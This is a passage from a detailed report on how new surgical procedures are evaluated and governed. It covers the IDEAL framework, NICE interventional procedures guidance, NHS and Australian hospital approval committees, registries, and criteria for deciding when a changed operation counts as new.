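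The argument for waiting becomes weaker in stage 2b, when there are enough patients for a useful comparison and the technique has largely settled. Waiting longer won't remove the problem of inexperience, because each surgeon still has to learn the operation after the surgical community has worked out how to do it. Corrigan, Brown and colleagues (2023) point out in *Surgical trial design for incorporating the effects of learning* that a large trial usually has to recruit surgeons who have only just taken up the operation.

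Researchers can restrict a trial to expert surgeons, but then the result may not apply to ordinary hospitals. If they include surgeons of all experience levels, the result depends on the mix, and the same operation could look worse than its rival if mostly beginners perform it and better if mostly experts do. Corrigan and colleagues want trials that measure the difference between the two operations at each level of experience, but they found no designs for doing this reliably.

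Several compromises would let randomisation start earlier. *Evaluating new surgical procedures*, an editorial in the *BMJ*, recommends starting a trial as soon as feasible, monitoring the surgeons' learning during it, and continuing well after they have learned the procedure. Tracker trials would also start early. Cook found no complete example of one in 2009, though British trials of repairing the aorta from inside the vessel had used parts of the idea.

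British researchers tried another compromise in a pilot trial called ROMIO, which Blazeby, Berrisford and colleagues (2015) describe in *Methods for evaluating innovative surgery*. The trial randomly assigned patients to one of two standard techniques or to a third that was still changing. The third group served as a stage 2b study and helped the researchers plan the main trial. IDEAL allows small randomised trials in stage 2b. The remaining disagreement is mainly about the earliest patients.

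### Use and misuse

IDEAL is voluntary, and it has no enforceable rules to stop a surgeon from going straight from the tenth patient to general use. The 2009 paper acknowledges that recommendations are futile unless someone can get people to adopt them. It looks to journal editors, funders, regulators and professional societies to do this, since they could refuse to publish, pay for or approve work that doesn't follow the recommendations.

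McCulloch and colleagues list programmes in Canada and the Netherlands that use IDEAL to assess new technologies, and a British public funder that has asked for stage 2b studies in several of its funding calls. There are versions of IDEAL for radiotherapy and physiotherapy, and *Health technology assessment of surgical robots* describes one for robots. DECIDE-AI, a reporting guideline for early clinical studies of AI systems that advise doctors, also draws on IDEAL.

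Papers cite IDEAL more often than they use it. By October 2017, 552 papers had cited its main publications. *No frugal innovation without frugal evaluation* (Bolton, Aruparayil and colleagues, 2024) reports that a review the following year found only 38 that had used the framework for studies in stages 1 to 2b, and that just one of those had a first author from a low- or middle-income country. One reason may be that surgeons in poorer countries often need to know whether an operation already supported by good trials elsewhere is safe with their own equipment, training and follow-up. Surgeons told Bolton and colleagues that repeating a full randomised trial in every country would be impractical.

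Researchers who do use IDEAL often use it loosely. In *Examining the application of the IDEAL framework in the reporting and evaluation* (2024), Richards, Cousins and colleagues analysed 48 papers on new procedures that cited the framework and were presented as IDEAL studies. Forty-two were case series or case reports, 41 were single-centre studies, and only one was a randomised trial. Trials are naturally scarce when many teams have only recently started to use the framework, and some operations should never reach a trial. Three of the papers reported that surgeons had abandoned the procedure, which is a useful result.

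The missing ethics approvals are harder to excuse. Eighteen of the 48 papers reported formal research approval, and 13 reported some kind of local approval, often without explaining clearly what it involved. Another five stated that the study had not needed approval or had not obtained it, and 12 did not mention approval. Some of those 12 teams may have had approval and not reported it. Still, all 48 papers came from researchers who had chosen to follow IDEAL, so practice elsewhere may well be worse.

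Richards and colleagues also found that the papers used words such as "innovation", "new" and "novel" without defining them. Definitions matter because researchers have to decide which stage an operation has reached before they can choose a type of study. Olivier, Elliott and colleagues (2025) reviewed 104 IDEAL studies in *Identifying and reporting modifications to surgical innovation* and found a "stage 1" study with 37 patients. Richards and colleagues suggest paying less attention to how new an operation is and more to how much is known about its risks.

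Part of the trouble is that weaker research is easier to do. McCulloch and colleagues note that a surgeon can write up old cases cheaply and quickly, usually without the approvals that a prospective study needs, and the paper still helps the surgeon's career. They suggest that journals reject most such papers. Hospitals could go further and allow a new operation only if the surgeon agrees to collect and submit the results. That requirement would give the stages some force, though the force would come from the hospital rather than the framework.

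### Does it make a difference?

The best evidence so far concerns the quality of research. McCulloch and colleagues compared random samples of surgical studies from 2000–04 and 2010–14, before and after the framework was published. Each sample had 25 papers. Several of the researchers belong to the IDEAL Collaboration, which maintains the framework. The share of randomised trials that had dealt with surgeons' learning rose from 20% to 44%, and the share that built on an earlier prospective study rose from 20% to 36%. But only 16% of early-stage studies in each period explained how the operation had changed, which is one of the main things IDEAL was meant to encourage.

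The samples were too small to rule out chance, and surgical research might have improved anyway. None of the sampled trials that built on earlier studies cited IDEAL. McCulloch and colleagues conclude that IDEAL had probably contributed only slightly.

No study seems to have established whether patients do better under IDEAL. Hirst and colleagues call for research on the framework's effects, including whether a stage 2b study makes a successful randomised trial more likely. Such research would be difficult because teams that choose to follow IDEAL are probably more careful than average, so their patients might do better for that reason alone. A fairer test would be to introduce IDEAL in some hospitals before others, in a random order, and compare outcomes for patients who have new operations there.

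## NICE guidance: national advice without a veto

NICE's guidance on interventional procedures covers England, Wales and Northern Ireland. NICE cannot forbid a procedure, but the NHS is supposed to follow the guidance, which makes it a firmer check than IDEAL.

### From a voluntary register to a national programme

In 1996 the medical royal colleges, the professional bodies for hospital specialists, founded the Safety and Efficacy Register for New Interventional Procedures (SERNIP). It listed new procedures and categorised each by how safe and effective it seemed. The scheme was entirely voluntary, had little funding and made a limited impact, according to *Safety and efficacy of interventional procedures* (Campbell and Maddern, 2003).

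A scandal over children's heart surgery led to a more ambitious system. At the Bristol Royal Infirmary (BRI), between 30 and 35 more babies died after open-heart surgery from 1991 to 1995 than in a typical English unit, according to the BRI Inquiry's *Final Report* of 2001. Surgeons there could introduce new techniques without formally notifying anyone, and no one outside the hospital was checking the results. The national advisory group for specialist services thought the Royal College of Surgeons or the health authorities were checking them, while the college thought the advisory group or the hospital was.

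New techniques were only part of the trouble in Bristol. The unit was also short of staff and split between two sites, teamwork was poor, and death rates were high even for less risky operations. Still, the BRI Inquiry wanted much tighter control of new procedures. Before using an untried invasive procedure for the first time, a clinician would have to satisfy the local research ethics committee that it was justified and in the patient's interests. Patients would be entitled to know how experimental the procedure was and how much experience the clinician had.

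The government accepted most of the inquiry's recommendations in January 2002, according to the Health Foundation. As a result of the scandal, NICE took over SERNIP's work with a much wider remit. In a 2003 circular, the Department of Health told clinicians to notify NICE when they first used a new procedure, and said it expected them and their hospitals to follow the guidance. NICE's *Interventional Procedures Programme process guide* (2009) describes these arrangements. The Scottish Health Department (2004) advised clinicians to seek approval from their organisation's clinical governance committee, which oversees the quality of care, before starting a new procedure.

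NICE had been publishing procedure guidance for 11 months by May 2004 (Hansard, 2004). The programme stayed separate until July 2025, when NICE brought it into its HealthTech programme, which also covers diagnostic tests, medical devices and digital technologies. Procedures that NICE had started to assess before 14 July remained under the old manual. NICE has also renumbered older guidance. For example, interventional procedures guidance 25 became HealthTech guidance 10 in January 2026, with no change to its recommendations.

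### How NICE assesses a procedure

Anyone can notify NICE of a procedure, though most notifications come from clinicians. Under NICE's *Interventional procedures programme manual* (2016), last updated in November 2025, a procedure merits notification if it is new and its effects are uncertain, or if it varies an established procedure in a way that might change its safety or efficacy. A small change in the length or position of a cut does not merit notification, nor does a surgeon's first attempt at an operation that others already perform routinely. The device regulator can also notify NICE if it receives reports of serious harm.

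NICE then checks that the procedure is within its remit. An established procedure qualifies only if new information has cast doubt on its safety or efficacy. If the procedure needs a device, at least one suitable device must have a CE mark, or the British equivalent, for that use.

If nobody in Britain is using the procedure yet, or there is no evidence to assess, NICE lists it and waits. The first patients may therefore have a new operation well before any guidance exists. While NICE prepares the guidance, clinicians and hospitals should make extra arrangements for consent, governance and audit.

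NICE then writes a scope, which typically takes about 10 weeks under its *Processes for developing guidance in the HealthTech programme*. The scope defines the procedure, the condition it treats, the alternatives and the outcomes that matter. NICE leaves out brand names because it is judging the procedure, not a particular device. If a procedure has different risks in two conditions, NICE may produce separate guidance for each.

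NICE staff or an outside assessment group then search for studies and write an evidence report. Randomised trials are often missing, so much of the evidence may come from case series. The report usually describes six to eight studies in detail and lists the rest in an appendix. The team gives priority to large studies, studies with long follow-up and reports of serious harms. It doesn't normally combine results from different studies statistically, but it can commission a full systematic review if the evidence is extensive or difficult to interpret.

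Publications may not mention every harm, so NICE also sends questionnaires to experts nominated by professional bodies. The experts report complications they have heard of or think possible, and say what training the procedure needs. If NICE can't find two suitable experts, it normally delays the guidance. Patients can describe what the procedure was like and how it affected their lives, but NICE depends on clinicians to give them questionnaires and goes ahead if none are returned.

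An independent committee considers all this. It gives more weight to longer survival or better quality of life than to improvements on a scan. A new procedure doesn't have to work better than the established one, because it may have other advantages, such as a faster recovery. If studies report different complication rates, the committee usually gives more weight to the higher ones.

How much safety evidence the committee needs depends on the disease. A few cases may be enough for a rare condition that kills quickly. For a common and fairly mild condition, the committee may want very large numbers of cases if experts suspect a rare but serious complication. When the committee calls the safety evidence adequate, it means that enough is known to make a recommendation, though the procedure may still be dangerous.

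The committee's draft is open for comment for 15 working days. The chair can decide a second meeting is unnecessary if the comments would not change the recommendations. Interested organisations then have 21 days to point out factual errors or breaches of NICE's process, but they can't use this stage to reopen a scientific disagreement. After that, NICE publishes the guidance. In 2009 it allowed 37 weeks from agreeing the scope to publishing the guidance, but it now gives only typical lengths for some stages.

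### The four recommendations

| Present name | Former name | When NICE uses it | What the clinician has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can be used | Standard arrangements | There is enough good and consistent evidence, and harms are usually no worse than with established procedures | Follow the usual rules on consent, audit and clinical governance |
| Can be used with evidence generation | Special arrangements | There is too little evidence, or significant uncertainty about safety or efficacy | Tell patients about the uncertainty and collect data through audit or research |
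| More research is needed | Research only | The procedure is still experimental, or serious doubts need settling before routine use | Offer it only in a study approved by a research ethics committee |
| Should not be used | Do not use | It doesn't work, or the risks are unacceptable | Not perform it |

The present names probably date from December 2024, when NICE logged changes to the manual's description of its recommendation types, although the entry doesn't list the names. The July 2025 entry is about the HealthTech merger. The names had changed before, since "standard arrangements" were called "normal arrangements" in 2009. "More research is needed" sounds milder than "research only", but the restriction is the same.

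NICE's choice between evidence generation and research affects patients. Under full research oversight, reviewers check the written information before patients receive it, and researchers collect and share safety data, according to Bristol BRC's *Updated process to oversee the safe introduction of new surgical procedures*. If NICE chooses evidence generation instead, a hospital can meet NICE's conditions through an audit, without applying to a research ethics committee.

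NICE can add its own conditions, sometimes recommending that only a specialist team perform a procedure or that surgeons have extra training. It can't recommend a minimum number of operations per surgeon or hospital, and leaves such standards to the bodies that pay for care.

### Standards for registries

To gather more evidence, NICE can recommend that clinicians enter patients in a trial that is already recruiting, but often there isn't one, and a new trial takes a long time to set up. The alternative is a registry. If there is no system for collecting data, NICE gives hospitals an audit form.

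Before recommending an established registry, NICE checks it against four standards:

- It should record every known case, whichever device the surgeon used. There should also be separate figures, such as device sales or routine hospital data, to show how many cases are missing.
- It should record the important outcomes and patient characteristics, along with any changes to the procedure or device. NICE or the device regulator helps to design it, together with representatives of the profession.
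- An independent group should oversee it, free of commercial interests, and intend to publish the results whatever they are.
- It should comply with data protection law.

Missing cases can make a registry misleading. Suppose it records 400 patients with a new implant, two of whom died, for a death rate of 0.5%. The registry alone would not show that cases were missing, but sales figures might show that surgeons have used 600 implants, leaving 200 patients unrecorded. If ten of those patients died, the true death rate is 2%.

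The standards don't set a minimum length of follow-up, so even a registry with complete records could miss late harms, as with transanal bowel surgery.

### The evidence behind 496 recommendations

*Decision-making by the NICE Interventional Procedures Advisory Committee* (Carroll, Dickson and colleagues, 2019) analysed 496 recommendations published between 2003 and 2018. For each, it recorded which types of study the committee had seen and how many patients those studies covered.

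| Recommendation | Number (share) | Mean number of patients in the evidence | Evidence included a systematic review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard arrangements | 248 (50%) | 4,867 | 38% |
| Special arrangements | 185 (37%) | 709 | 20% |
| Research only | 55 (11%) | 386 | 15% |
| Do not use | 8 (2%) | 2,012 | 5 of 8 |

The means for standard arrangements, special arrangements and research only are adjusted to exclude the most extreme totals. One procedure with special arrangements had evidence on 568,782 patients, which raised the unadjusted mean for that category to 3,937.

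The number of patients studied was the strongest single predictor of a favourable recommendation. The odds of standard arrangements were about ten times as high with evidence on 1,000 to 4,999 patients as with evidence on fewer than 100. The eight rejected procedures also had a fair amount of evidence, which makes sense because the committee needs data to conclude that a procedure doesn't work or is too dangerous.

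In some cases, the committee's recommendation depended on more than the number of patients studied. It had evidence on only 226 patients for balloon pulmonary angioplasty, in which doctors widen lung arteries narrowed by old blood clots. It still recommended standard arrangements for patients who could not have surgery, because they had few or no alternatives, and special arrangements for those who could. The committee restricted stents for narrowed brain arteries to research, despite a systematic review and data on 2,241 patients, because the procedure had clear safety risks, uncertain benefit and too little long-term follow-up.

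Favourable recommendations became rarer. The odds of standard arrangements fell by about 10% a year, or roughly four-fifths over 15 years. By the end of the period, NICE was restricting more procedures to research than it gave standard arrangements. Each of the 18 procedures with standard arrangements in the 2017 and 2018 sample had evidence from at least one randomised trial or systematic review. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the committee had probably begun to demand more evidence.

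This may well be right, but their method probably exaggerates the trend. They used the guidance on NICE's website in August 2018. NICE routinely reviewed its guidance every three years unless a procedure had standard arrangements, and the new version replaced the old one. Many cautious early recommendations had therefore probably dropped out of the sample while the favourable ones stayed, making the early committee look more lenient than it was.

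The early procedures may also have included more established ones, which would have had more evidence behind them. Carroll and colleagues could not rule this out because they could not separate new procedures from established ones. These explanations do less to account for the rise in systematic reviews among favourable recommendations, though researchers were also publishing more of these reviews.

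### Costs, payment and capacity

The committee judges only safety and efficacy. It doesn't consider whether a procedure is worth the money, and the NHS has no duty to pay for the procedures it recommends. (The duty to pay for keyhole bowel cancer surgery arose because it went through a separate NICE programme, technology appraisal.)

Local payers can therefore be stricter than NICE. MSE ICB, the NHS payer for mid and south Essex, will not pay even for a procedure with standard arrangements until it has approved a business case (*Interventional Procedure Guidance*, 2024). It also will not pay for procedures with special arrangements where the evidence on safety or efficacy is inadequate, which is usually why NICE chose special arrangements. Such a policy makes it hard for hospitals to collect the data NICE wants, because nobody will pay for the operations.

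Lourenco, Grant and colleagues interviewed 14 NHS decision-makers in 2008 for *Local decision-makers views' of national guidance on interventional procedures in the UK* (2010). Those who paid for care found the guidance less useful without information on costs. One described a patient and a family doctor who wanted the NHS to pay for a procedure because NICE had issued guidance on it. They had assumed that guidance meant approval, but NICE had only set out precautions. Fourteen interviews are too few to show how common such misunderstandings were.

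NICE also covers only a small part of surgery. In the early 2000s, a systematic review cost SERNIP's Australian counterpart £30,000 to £50,000 on average, according to Campbell and Maddern. At that price, full reviews of the 30 or so procedures NICE covers each year would have cost £0.9 million to £1.5 million. The shorter evidence report is cheaper, but NICE can assess a procedure only if it hears about it, and it relies mainly on clinicians to report what they are doing.

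### Should the guidance be binding?

Campbell, who chaired NICE's procedures committee, wanted to protect patients without discouraging innovation. He and Maddern wrote in 2003 that NICE intended to collect data on every case of a procedure under special scrutiny, not to restrict its use. They hoped the data would quickly show whether the procedure was safe. The Royal College of Surgeons of England endorsed the programme, according to Pharmafile's *NICE launches intervention assessment programme*.

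The best reason for keeping the guidance advisory is that NICE needs surgeons to notify it of procedures, give expert opinions and supply data. Some might keep quiet about a procedure if notifying NICE could lead to a ban. Campbell and Maddern expected doctors to want assurances that the programme would protect them as well as their patients, including from legal risk.

Weak evidence is a less convincing reason for leaving NICE without a veto. NICE often has little evidence to go on, and a simple choice between approval and refusal would suit many procedures badly, but a regulator with legal powers could also allow a procedure on condition that surgeons collect data. Binding rules could include exceptions for patients with unusual needs.

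The obvious objection to advice is that surgeons can ignore it. By 1990 the Bristol clinicians had figures showing that their results were worse than other units', but they carried on. One of Lourenco and colleagues' interviewees complained that NICE sent its guidance out "into a vacuum" and left hospitals to deal with it as they liked.

Advice can still influence hospitals if other organisations support it. Campbell and Maddern report that Australian hospitals generally acted on the advice of the country's register, though Maddern was the register's surgical director. In England in 2009, hospital inspections and the NHS negligence insurance scheme's standards reinforced the arrangements for following NICE guidance. Courts can also take the guidance into account. Later studies have looked at how often hospitals follow it.

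The case for making NICE's advice binding is strongest where NICE restricts a procedure to research or advises against using it. These two categories made up only 63 of the 496 recommendations that Carroll and colleagues analysed, so making them binding would not affect most procedures. Where NICE asks for more evidence, a legal duty to submit results would produce the data and still let surgeons choose which operation to perform. Either change would need powers that NICE doesn't have, and might make surgeons less willing to notify it of new procedures.

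The Bristol inquiry wanted someone to review an untried procedure before the first patient had it. NICE waits until a procedure is in use and there is evidence to assess, and until then the surgeon and the hospital decide. Even binding guidance would therefore not have provided the check the inquiry wanted.

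## Hospital committees and national registries

The medical director of an NHS hospital often delegates decisions on new procedures to a new-procedure committee, which may be a separate body or part of a wider committee on the quality of care. Surgeons and anaesthetists usually sit on it with managers, some of whom know about audit, according to Blazeby and colleagues. The committee seldom includes patients or methodologists (specialists in designing and judging studies).

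In an older paper, *The introduction of new interventional procedures in the British National Health Service* (2010), Lourenco, Grant and colleagues gave a slightly different account, based on the same 14 interviews as their study of NICE guidance. The committees their interviewees described generally had patient and ethics representatives. But the researchers had found some of the interviewees through NICE's procedures committee, so their hospitals may have been better organised than most.

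### Getting a procedure approved

An NHS trust is an organisation that runs one or more hospitals. Royal Wolverhampton NHS Trust's *Introduction of New Clinical Techniques and Interventional Procedures* (2022) includes the application form for approval. Applicants need approval for any procedure that nobody has done at the trust, even if they have done it many times elsewhere. They also need approval for their own first use of a procedure in the NHS, and for a change in technique likely to affect safety or results. If in doubt, they must assume the procedure is new.

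Applicants state how many times they have watched and performed the procedure, and provide evidence of training for everyone who will carry it out. They describe the benefits and risks, list any published research, and say how many patients they will treat at first and how they will choose them. They must also say whether anyone has audited the existing treatment, because without an audit there will be nothing to compare the new results with. Up to five senior clinicians and managers sign the form before the committee decides.

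If NICE has issued no guidance, or does not support the procedure, the Wolverhampton committee can still approve it on three conditions. The clinician must have met an outside training standard, patients must know about the uncertainty and the alternatives, and the audit must be good enough to show whether the trust should keep using the procedure. This is looser than NICE's *About interventional procedures guidance*, under which clinicians should use a procedure without guidance only in research or, exceptionally, for individually named patients.

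The committee can ask for more training or supervision before it agrees. Its approval covers only the clinicians named on the form, so a colleague who wants to do the same operation has to apply too. In an emergency when no other treatment is available, the clinician can ask the clinical director and the chief medical officer for permission, but still needs the committee's approval before using the procedure routinely.

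Worcestershire Acute Hospitals NHS Trust's *Policy for the Introduction of New Procedures, Techniques or Major Changes* (2026) has four layers of approval, ending with the trust's management board. The applicant has to make a clinical case and, unless the cost is minimal, a full business case. Lourenco and colleagues' interviewees saw cost as the main obstacle to a new procedure, and one said that company sales representatives sometimes wrote the business case for the clinician. When that happens, the committee relies partly on the seller's account of what the procedure will cost and save.

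### Hospitals in Australia and North America

Monash Health, a public hospital group in Melbourne, monitors a new procedure for longer than either English trust's policy requires. Its *Technology/Clinical Practice Committee (TCPC)* requires clinicians to get approval before they treat the first patient. They then send the committee a progress report and an audit of patients' outcomes every six months, normally for two years. If they have stopped using the procedure, they must explain why. After two years with good results, they can apply to have the procedure reclassified as standard practice, but the reports continue until the committee agrees.

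The committee also reviews research projects that involve a new procedure, but only for costs, practical arrangements and credentialing. The research ethics committee still has to approve the study.

Monash Health publishes the titles of applications going back to 2015. There were 11 in 2025 and two in 2024. The 2018 list includes transanal total mesorectal excision, the bowel operation that Norway suspended the following year. The titles don't show what the committee decided, but the committee provides summaries of its decisions on request.

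Other Australian hospitals may do things differently. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care has national guidance to help them write their own policies, *Introduction of new interventional procedures and clinical practice innovations*. In *A Multidisciplinary Model for the Governance of Clinical Innovation*, Wiersma, Kerridge and Lipworth (2025) still describe oversight of new treatments as fragmented and hard for doctors to navigate.

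North American hospitals also rely on local review. One of the proposals that Cousins and colleagues compared, from the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, calls for review when a procedure has changed significantly or is new to the hospital. The hospital's surgeons mostly found its policy easy to use. One American proposal would have a local committee oversee a staged rollout of operations that nobody has yet performed on a large scale. Another would send first-in-human procedures, high-risk ones and those with no outcome data to an institutional review board, the American equivalent of a research ethics committee. Cousins and colleagues found all these proposals unclear about when a new procedure needs to be part of a research study.

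### What 113 NHS policies require

As part of the INTRODUCE project, Cousins and colleagues carried out the largest review of such policies. In 2017 and 2018 they approached all 150 acute hospital trusts in England and the seven health boards in Wales. Twenty said they had no policy and nine did not reply. The researchers obtained 113 usable policies, 50 of which were past their review date.

Under most policies, a procedure went to the local committee if it was new to the organisation (69 policies) or new to the clinician (67). Only 36 policies required evidence for the procedure. A surgeon introducing a well-tested operation from another hospital could therefore face much the same process as one attempting an operation that had never been done.

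Only 34 policies explained when to apply to a research ethics committee, and they often conflicted with the others:

| Situation | Policies that left it to the local committee | Policies that recommended a research ethics committee |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain or changed outcomes | 28 | 5 |
| Clinician needs extra training | 26 | 2 |
| First use anywhere | 6 | 7 |

Two policies recommended both routes for uncertain outcomes. Vague wording was part of the problem. No policy defined an "established" technique, and only two suggested how little evidence would count as insufficient. Under one policy, an innovative treatment was research only if it involved gene therapy. Almost all the policies discussed NICE guidance, but only 15 stated explicitly that a procedure NICE had restricted to research needed approval from a research ethics committee.

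These findings are about written policies, and a sensible committee can make good decisions under a badly written one. Trusts may also have improved their policies since 2018, though Worcestershire's, approved in July 2026, suggests that change has been slow. It still relies on whether a procedure is new to the trust or to the consultant, and its main text doesn't mention research ethics committees.

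### A year in five hospitals

Blazeby and colleagues studied the decisions of committees at five English trusts from February 2022 to January 2023. The committees held 30 meetings and considered 35 procedures. The study counts 16 procedures with national guidance and 22 without, a total of 38, probably because three procedures came up at more than one trust.

The committees followed the guidance for 10 of the 16. Some departures from NICE's approach look more like mistakes than defiance. Three hospitals cited NICE guidance on keyhole surgery when they approved robot-assisted operations for standard care. Hospitals also cited three NICE briefings on medical technology as if they were guidance, although the briefings contained no recommendation about how to govern a procedure.

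Of the 22 without guidance, committees allowed 18 to go ahead as standard care with audit, restricted three to research, and refused one, a laser device for glaucoma. One of the three restricted to research was a treatment for eye pressure so low that it damages sight, and the committee first approved its use in ten patients.

Hospitals notified NICE of only two of the 22. NICE advised standard care for both, because each modified a treatment whose safety was already well known. Some of the other 20 may have been too minor for NICE to assess, such as one that replaced nitrous oxide with carbon dioxide during a procedure. But those 20 also included seven devices that the researchers classed as new.

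Blazeby and colleagues overstate their finding when they call compliance with NICE guidance very low, since 16 decisions are compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 40% to 80%. Five hospitals, one of them a specialist eye hospital, can't represent the whole country. The hospitals knew that researchers were watching, which probably made them more careful. The study covers only the procedures that clinicians took to a committee, so it can't show how many they started without asking.

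### When to stop

Approval matters less if the hospital can stop a procedure as soon as it goes wrong. NHS policies are weak on this too. A 2025 paper in *BMJ Open Quality* by Wallis, Cousins and colleagues examined how the policies deal with monitoring. Blazeby and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, report that it found the policies lacked guidance on reporting and monitoring adverse events and on when to abandon a procedure.

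Wolverhampton's policy has a stopping rule. The clinician must report any significant or unexpected incident at the earliest opportunity, and nobody may do a similar procedure until the chief medical officer agrees. Worcestershire's policy has no automatic halt, but managers report possible risks at a performance review and may add them to a risk register. Both trusts require an audit, which Worcestershire's clinicians must complete within a year.

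A rule like Wolverhampton's works best for a single alarming event, such as an unexpected death. It is less likely to catch a common complication that happens somewhat too often. Suppose surgeons expect 5% of patients to have a leak after a new bowel operation, but the true rate is 10%. A hospital that treats 20 patients in the first year expects one leak. At the true rate, it still has a 39% chance of seeing one or none, in which case the audit will look fine. If ten such hospitals combined their results, they would have 200 patients and expect ten leaks. The chance of seeing ten or fewer at the true rate would be about 1%.

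So a better audit form would help only a little. Most hospitals do too few of any new procedure to judge it by themselves.

### Local control

The best argument for leaving decisions to hospitals is that much of the relevant information is local. A national body can judge the published evidence on an operation, but it doesn't know whether a particular surgeon has finished the training, whether the ward nurses can recognise the complications, or whether an intensive care bed is available. A hospital can also name the people allowed to operate and stop them the same day.

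Hospitals probably also decide faster than NICE, although Blazeby and colleagues did not measure how long decisions took. Monash Health's committee is scheduled to meet nine times in 2026. Applications are due two weeks before each meeting, and applicants receive a decision or a request for more information within two weeks of presenting. NICE's 2009 timetable for guidance was 37 weeks.

The number of decisions is also a problem. The five trusts made 38 in a year. If all 150 acute trusts that Cousins and colleagues approached in England were equally busy, they would make more than 1,100 a year, while NICE covers about 30 procedures. Although this is a rough guess from a small sample, and many of the decisions would concern the same procedures, NICE could hardly make them all.

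But the local knowledge that helps a committee assess a team is not much use for deciding whether a new device is safe. Two of the five hospitals considered the same new device for treating a narrowed urethra, the tube that carries urine out of the body. One restricted it to research, and the other approved it for standard care. Differences in the teams' experience might justify different training conditions, but it is harder to see how they could make the device experimental in one hospital and routine in the other.

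A committee without methodologists may also struggle to judge how strong the evidence from a promising case series is. One of Lourenco and colleagues' interviewees doubted how scientific the assessments were and called them "probably an emotional feel". Members know the applicants and sometimes have a stake in the decision. Another interviewee recalled a panel member whose wife needed the procedure under discussion. The panel allowed the procedure, but only for named patients.

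Some clinicians don't apply at all. If they can get hold of the equipment, one interviewee said, "they just get on and do it". Others may not know that there is a process. The people who pay for care could in theory stop an unsafe procedure, one of them thought, but in practice they often didn't know what hospitals were doing.

Cousins and colleagues propose that local committees approve only procedures with published evidence of safety and efficacy, and that research ethics committees review the rest. That seems right for an untried operation or a device with no results in patients. It would be excessive for a small change. The patient representatives who advised the study also worried that more ethics applications could discourage surgeons from taking part. The researchers accept that ethics review of early studies would have to become more efficient.

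### A national record

*Effective national guidance for the introduction of innovative surgeries is lacking* (Richards, Cousins and colleagues, 2018) supported calls for clearer rules after a patient died following a robotic heart-valve operation in Newcastle in 2015. Bristol BRC has since worked with NICE, the Health Research Authority (which oversees research in the NHS) and members of the public on a flow diagram that sets out who does what. Clinicians follow NICE guidance, or notify NICE if there is none. NICE gathers information and decides whether the procedure is established. The hospital committee checks that clinicians comply and have the training and resources they need.

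This depends on hospitals notifying NICE. Worcestershire's new policy requires clinicians to check whether NICE has evaluated a procedure, but it doesn't make anyone responsible for notifying NICE if it hasn't. Hospitals also need to know how NICE replied to other hospitals, and Blazeby and colleagues want those replies shared across the NHS.

They also call for an open national database of the new procedures that hospitals are carrying out. In its simplest form, it would list procedures and hold no patient records. A committee considering the urethral device could look up which other hospitals had applied to use it, what they had decided and on what conditions. It could ask their surgeons about problems. NICE could see which procedures were spreading and assess those sooner.

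A list would not show how patients fared, though, unless hospitals also submitted results for every patient, as they do to registries of particular treatments such as heart valve replacement through a catheter. A registry covering all new procedures could combine small numbers from many hospitals, like the 200 bowel patients above. It could also record operations that surgeons had given up. But it would be much harder to run than a list, because the important outcomes differ from one procedure to the next and hospitals would need staff to collect them.

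No such database seems to exist in Britain yet. The voluntary register that the royal colleges set up in 1996 had little money or influence. University Hospitals of North Midlands NHS Trust noted in *Consultants Using New Interventional Procedures or Undertaking Major Modifications to Existing Techniques* (2019) that comprehensive registers of procedures were unavailable, so it would rely on local experts to decide what was new. It kept a register of its own approvals. NICE has a partial national record, because its *Remit for interventional procedures* requires it to publish its decisions on whether procedures fall within its remit. That record can include only the procedures NICE hears about, and it doesn't follow patients.

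Ordinary hospital data can't easily fill the gap either. NHS staff record each operation with a standard code, but in 2008 new procedures generally had no code when they were introduced. According to one of Lourenco and colleagues' interviewees, coders called them something else. NICE now works with the NHS's coding service to recommend codes for procedures that have guidance. Procedures without guidance most need watching, but they may still be hard to find in the data.

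Using what committees already collect would probably be the cheapest way to start. Wolverhampton's form records the procedure, the NICE guidance, the evidence, the operators' experience and the planned number of patients, and a committee could send those details to a national database whenever it approved an application. It could also make later results a condition of continued approval, as Monash Health does within its own hospitals. The database would still miss procedures that surgeons never took to a committee, unless someone checked it against other figures such as device sales.

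## When does a changed operation count as new?

Every control on new operations needs a criterion for when a surgeon must seek review before going ahead. Surgeons vary their technique constantly, so reviewing every variation would overwhelm committees, but reviewing only dramatic inventions would leave most new practice unreviewed.

Rogers, Lotz and colleagues (2014) interviewed 18 Australian surgeons for *Identifying surgical innovation* and found no uniform view of what separates innovation from ordinary variation. The surgeons mentioned five distinguishing features: newness, the degree of change, the level of risk, the impact, and a need for formal processes. The last feature doesn't help a committee that is trying to decide whether a formal process is needed.

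### Four possible triggers

The narrowest trigger treats an operation as new only if nobody anywhere has done it before. It covers the first attempt, which is the riskiest, but none after that. The second hospital to try the operation may know hardly more than the first did, especially if the first has published nothing.

A hospital can instead ask whether the operation is new to the hospital or new to the surgeon. Cousins and colleagues found that most NHS policies use one or both of these triggers. Both are easy to check and address the real risk to patients during the learning curve, but they also send many well-tested operations to the committee. *Conceptualising Surgical Innovation* (Birchley, Ives and colleagues, 2019) reports that researchers disagree about whether a move to a new hospital should count as innovation.

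The fourth trigger is a likely difference in safety or efficacy. NICE uses this test and gives a slightly moved or lengthened cut as an example of a change too small to report. It is the most sensible test in principle, since safety is the reason for review. But someone has to predict the effect of a change before there are any results, and that person is often the surgeon who wants to make the change.

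Sources disagree even about the example of the cut. The Royal College of Surgeons of England's *Surgical Innovation, New Techniques and Technologies* (2019) reproduces a definition that lists "different incision position or size" among its examples of innovative techniques. Both views can be right, because a change to the size or position of a cut can be trivial, such as moving it a centimetre to get a better view, or part of a major change, such as the switch to keyhole surgery.

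Payment can also trigger an assessment, though not reliably. In Australia, a procedure that needs a new Medicare billing item usually goes to an advisory committee for assessment. According to *New surgical technology*, surgeons introduced keyhole gallbladder removal in 1991 under an existing item, so no assessment took place.

### The Macquarie definition and checklist

The definition in the College's guide comes from researchers at Macquarie University in Australia, who published it in 2015. They count an operation as innovative if its technique or device is new in at least one of three ways:

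- It is altogether new, like the first face transplant.
- It is new to that part of the body, as when surgeons first use a keyhole camera in a different organ.
- It is new to a group of patients whose results may differ, such as children.

An operation does not count as new if it is new only to the hospital or the surgeon. The researchers call that an introduction, and the operation itself may be decades old.

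The Macquarie Surgical Innovation Identification Tool is a checklist for use before a planned operation. Its first questions are whether the hospital and the surgeon have each used all the techniques, instruments and devices before. The next are whether using them is routine for the patient's condition, sex, age and other illnesses. Any "no" leads to further questions about training, what is known about the likely results, and whether other surgeons would want to read about the results.

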